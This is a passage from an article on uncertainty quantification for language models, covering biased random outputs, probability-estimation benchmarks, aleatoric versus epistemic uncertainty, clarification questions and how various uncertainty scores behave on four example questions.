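Matching a distribution matters more when someone asks a model for a random result. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten such requests, including a coin flip, a die roll and a card draw. They ran each request five times, then five more with wording such as "fair" or "uniformly at random".

Both models gave only possible results, but they always answered "heads" for the coin and "4" for the die. GPT-4.1 gave "4" an average probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt specified a fair die, instead of 1/6. DeepSeek reportedly gave "4" an average probability of 0.30 for the first wording and 0.59 for the second. At those probabilities, the chance of ten fours in a row would be about 1 in 5,600, so the reported figures probably don't describe how the service chose its answers.

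An entropy score would wrongly make the biased model look more reliable than a fair die. If GPT-4.1 spread the remaining 0.04 evenly over the other five numbers, its entropy would be 0.23, compared with 1.79 for the fair die. But its epistemic uncertainty, as Tomov and colleagues define it, would be 2.24, while the fair die's would be 0. The answer "4" is fine for a single roll in a board game but useless for a simulation of a thousand rolls.

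In other tasks, the user wants the probability itself. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built three artificial worlds where they can calculate the exact probability of an outcome. In one, a model reads a short description of a research paper and estimates its chance of acceptance. The description leaves out some of the factors that decide the outcome, so papers with the same description can be accepted or rejected. For one paper, the true probability is 0.860. A model that reports 0.95 is wrong even if the paper is accepted, with a KL divergence of about 0.06.

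Calibration alone would not reveal all such errors, because a model that reported the overall acceptance rate for every paper would be perfectly calibrated. Dai and colleagues compared 16 models. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence on paper acceptance, and Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds, loan defaults and hidden messages between AI agents.

### Whether to keep the two kinds of uncertainty

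The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the available information. Liang and colleagues give the example of two classes that overlap on one feature but separate on a second. The uncertainty is aleatoric when only the first feature is available, but becomes epistemic if someone can measure the second. In a conversation, the user can often supply the missing information, so calling the uncertainty irreducible is misleading. Liang and colleagues cite several researchers who reject the standard Bayesian interpretation for language models and propose new categories.

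An interactive system can instead ask the user for the missing detail, choosing the follow-up question whose answer would reduce the entropy most. "Which President Bush?" would reduce it from 0.69 to 0, while "Which country?" would leave it unchanged. This is a practical use of the mutual information from input clarification. The best question also depends on the model, so *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) treats ambiguity as model-dependent. If a model had learned about only one President Bush, its answers would show no ambiguity.

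*Why Don't You Know?* distinguishes three sources of uncertainty, each of which calls for a different action. But current scores don't reliably indicate which action to take. Without special instructions, the three models tested asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of unclear questions. On a mixture of clear and unclear questions, stated confidence was the best score for Qwen, with a PRR of 0.556, but its PRR for Llama was only 0.372, well below semantic density's 0.660.

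The main practical argument for keeping the distinction is that it could improve error detection. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that uncertainty scores predict errors better on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones, so they trained a separate error predictor for each type. With Qwen3 14B on AmbigQA, this raised the PRR from 0.421 to 0.471 for semantic entropy and from 0.555 to 0.575 for six scores combined.

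Larger gains in the same experiments are less convincing. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy improved from 0.641 to 0.673 with the dataset's ambiguity labels, but to 0.759 with labels predicted by another classifier. Predicted labels should not work better than the labels they approximate. The classifier can use other information about the model's answers, so it may be detecting errors directly. On a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, the PRR rose to about 0.97 with the true labels. However, both "yes" and "no" counted as correct for the ambiguous questions, so the "ambiguous" label already showed that the answer would be marked correct.

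*Uncovering Confident Failures* measures epistemic uncertainty by comparing several models of similar size. It takes the similarity among a model's own answers and subtracts their similarity to other models' answers. If one model always answers 1868 and another always answers 1871, the difference is 1, although each model is perfectly consistent. If two models both split evenly between Quayle and Cheney, any two answers match half the time, whether or not they come from the same model, so the difference is 0. Both results are as desired. But the difference is also 0 if every model names the Great Wall, or if every model guesses evenly among the same ten birth years.

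These examples support distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty when there is separate evidence for each, such as a user's clarification or another model's answers, but not labeling the entropy of a single model's answers as either kind.

### The four test questions

The table shows what each type of score would probably give for the four test questions. "High" means the score indicates an unreliable answer, so an ideal score for detecting errors would be low, high, high and low, in that order. "E" marks cells supported by experiments on similar questions, and "R" marks cells inferred from the formula or from related results. No experiment used the imagined model.

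| Score | Capital of France (right) | Painter's birth year (a guess) | Structure visible from the Moon (wrong) | Bush's vice-president (right either way) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | low (E) | high (E) | low (E) | high (R) |
| Agreement among samples | low (E) | high (E) | low (E) | high (R) |
| Agreement among rewordings | low (E) | high (E) | low (R) | high, unless all rewordings imply the same president (R) |
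| Gradients | low (R) | slightly raised (R) | low for the gradient norm (R), often high when noise is added (E) | highest of the four for the gradient norm (R) |
| Attention with token probabilities | low (E) | high (E) | low (E) | high (R) |
| Distance from correct answers | low (E) | high (R) | low (E) | low (R) |
| Conformal prediction | a set with only Paris (R) | a set of ten years (R) | a set with only the Great Wall (R) | a set with both names (R) |
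| Stated confidence | low (E) | often too low (E) | usually low (R) | depends on the model (E) |
| Doubt in explanations | low (E) | raised if the model writes out its doubts (R) | low (R) | usually low, as few answers mention the missing context (E) |
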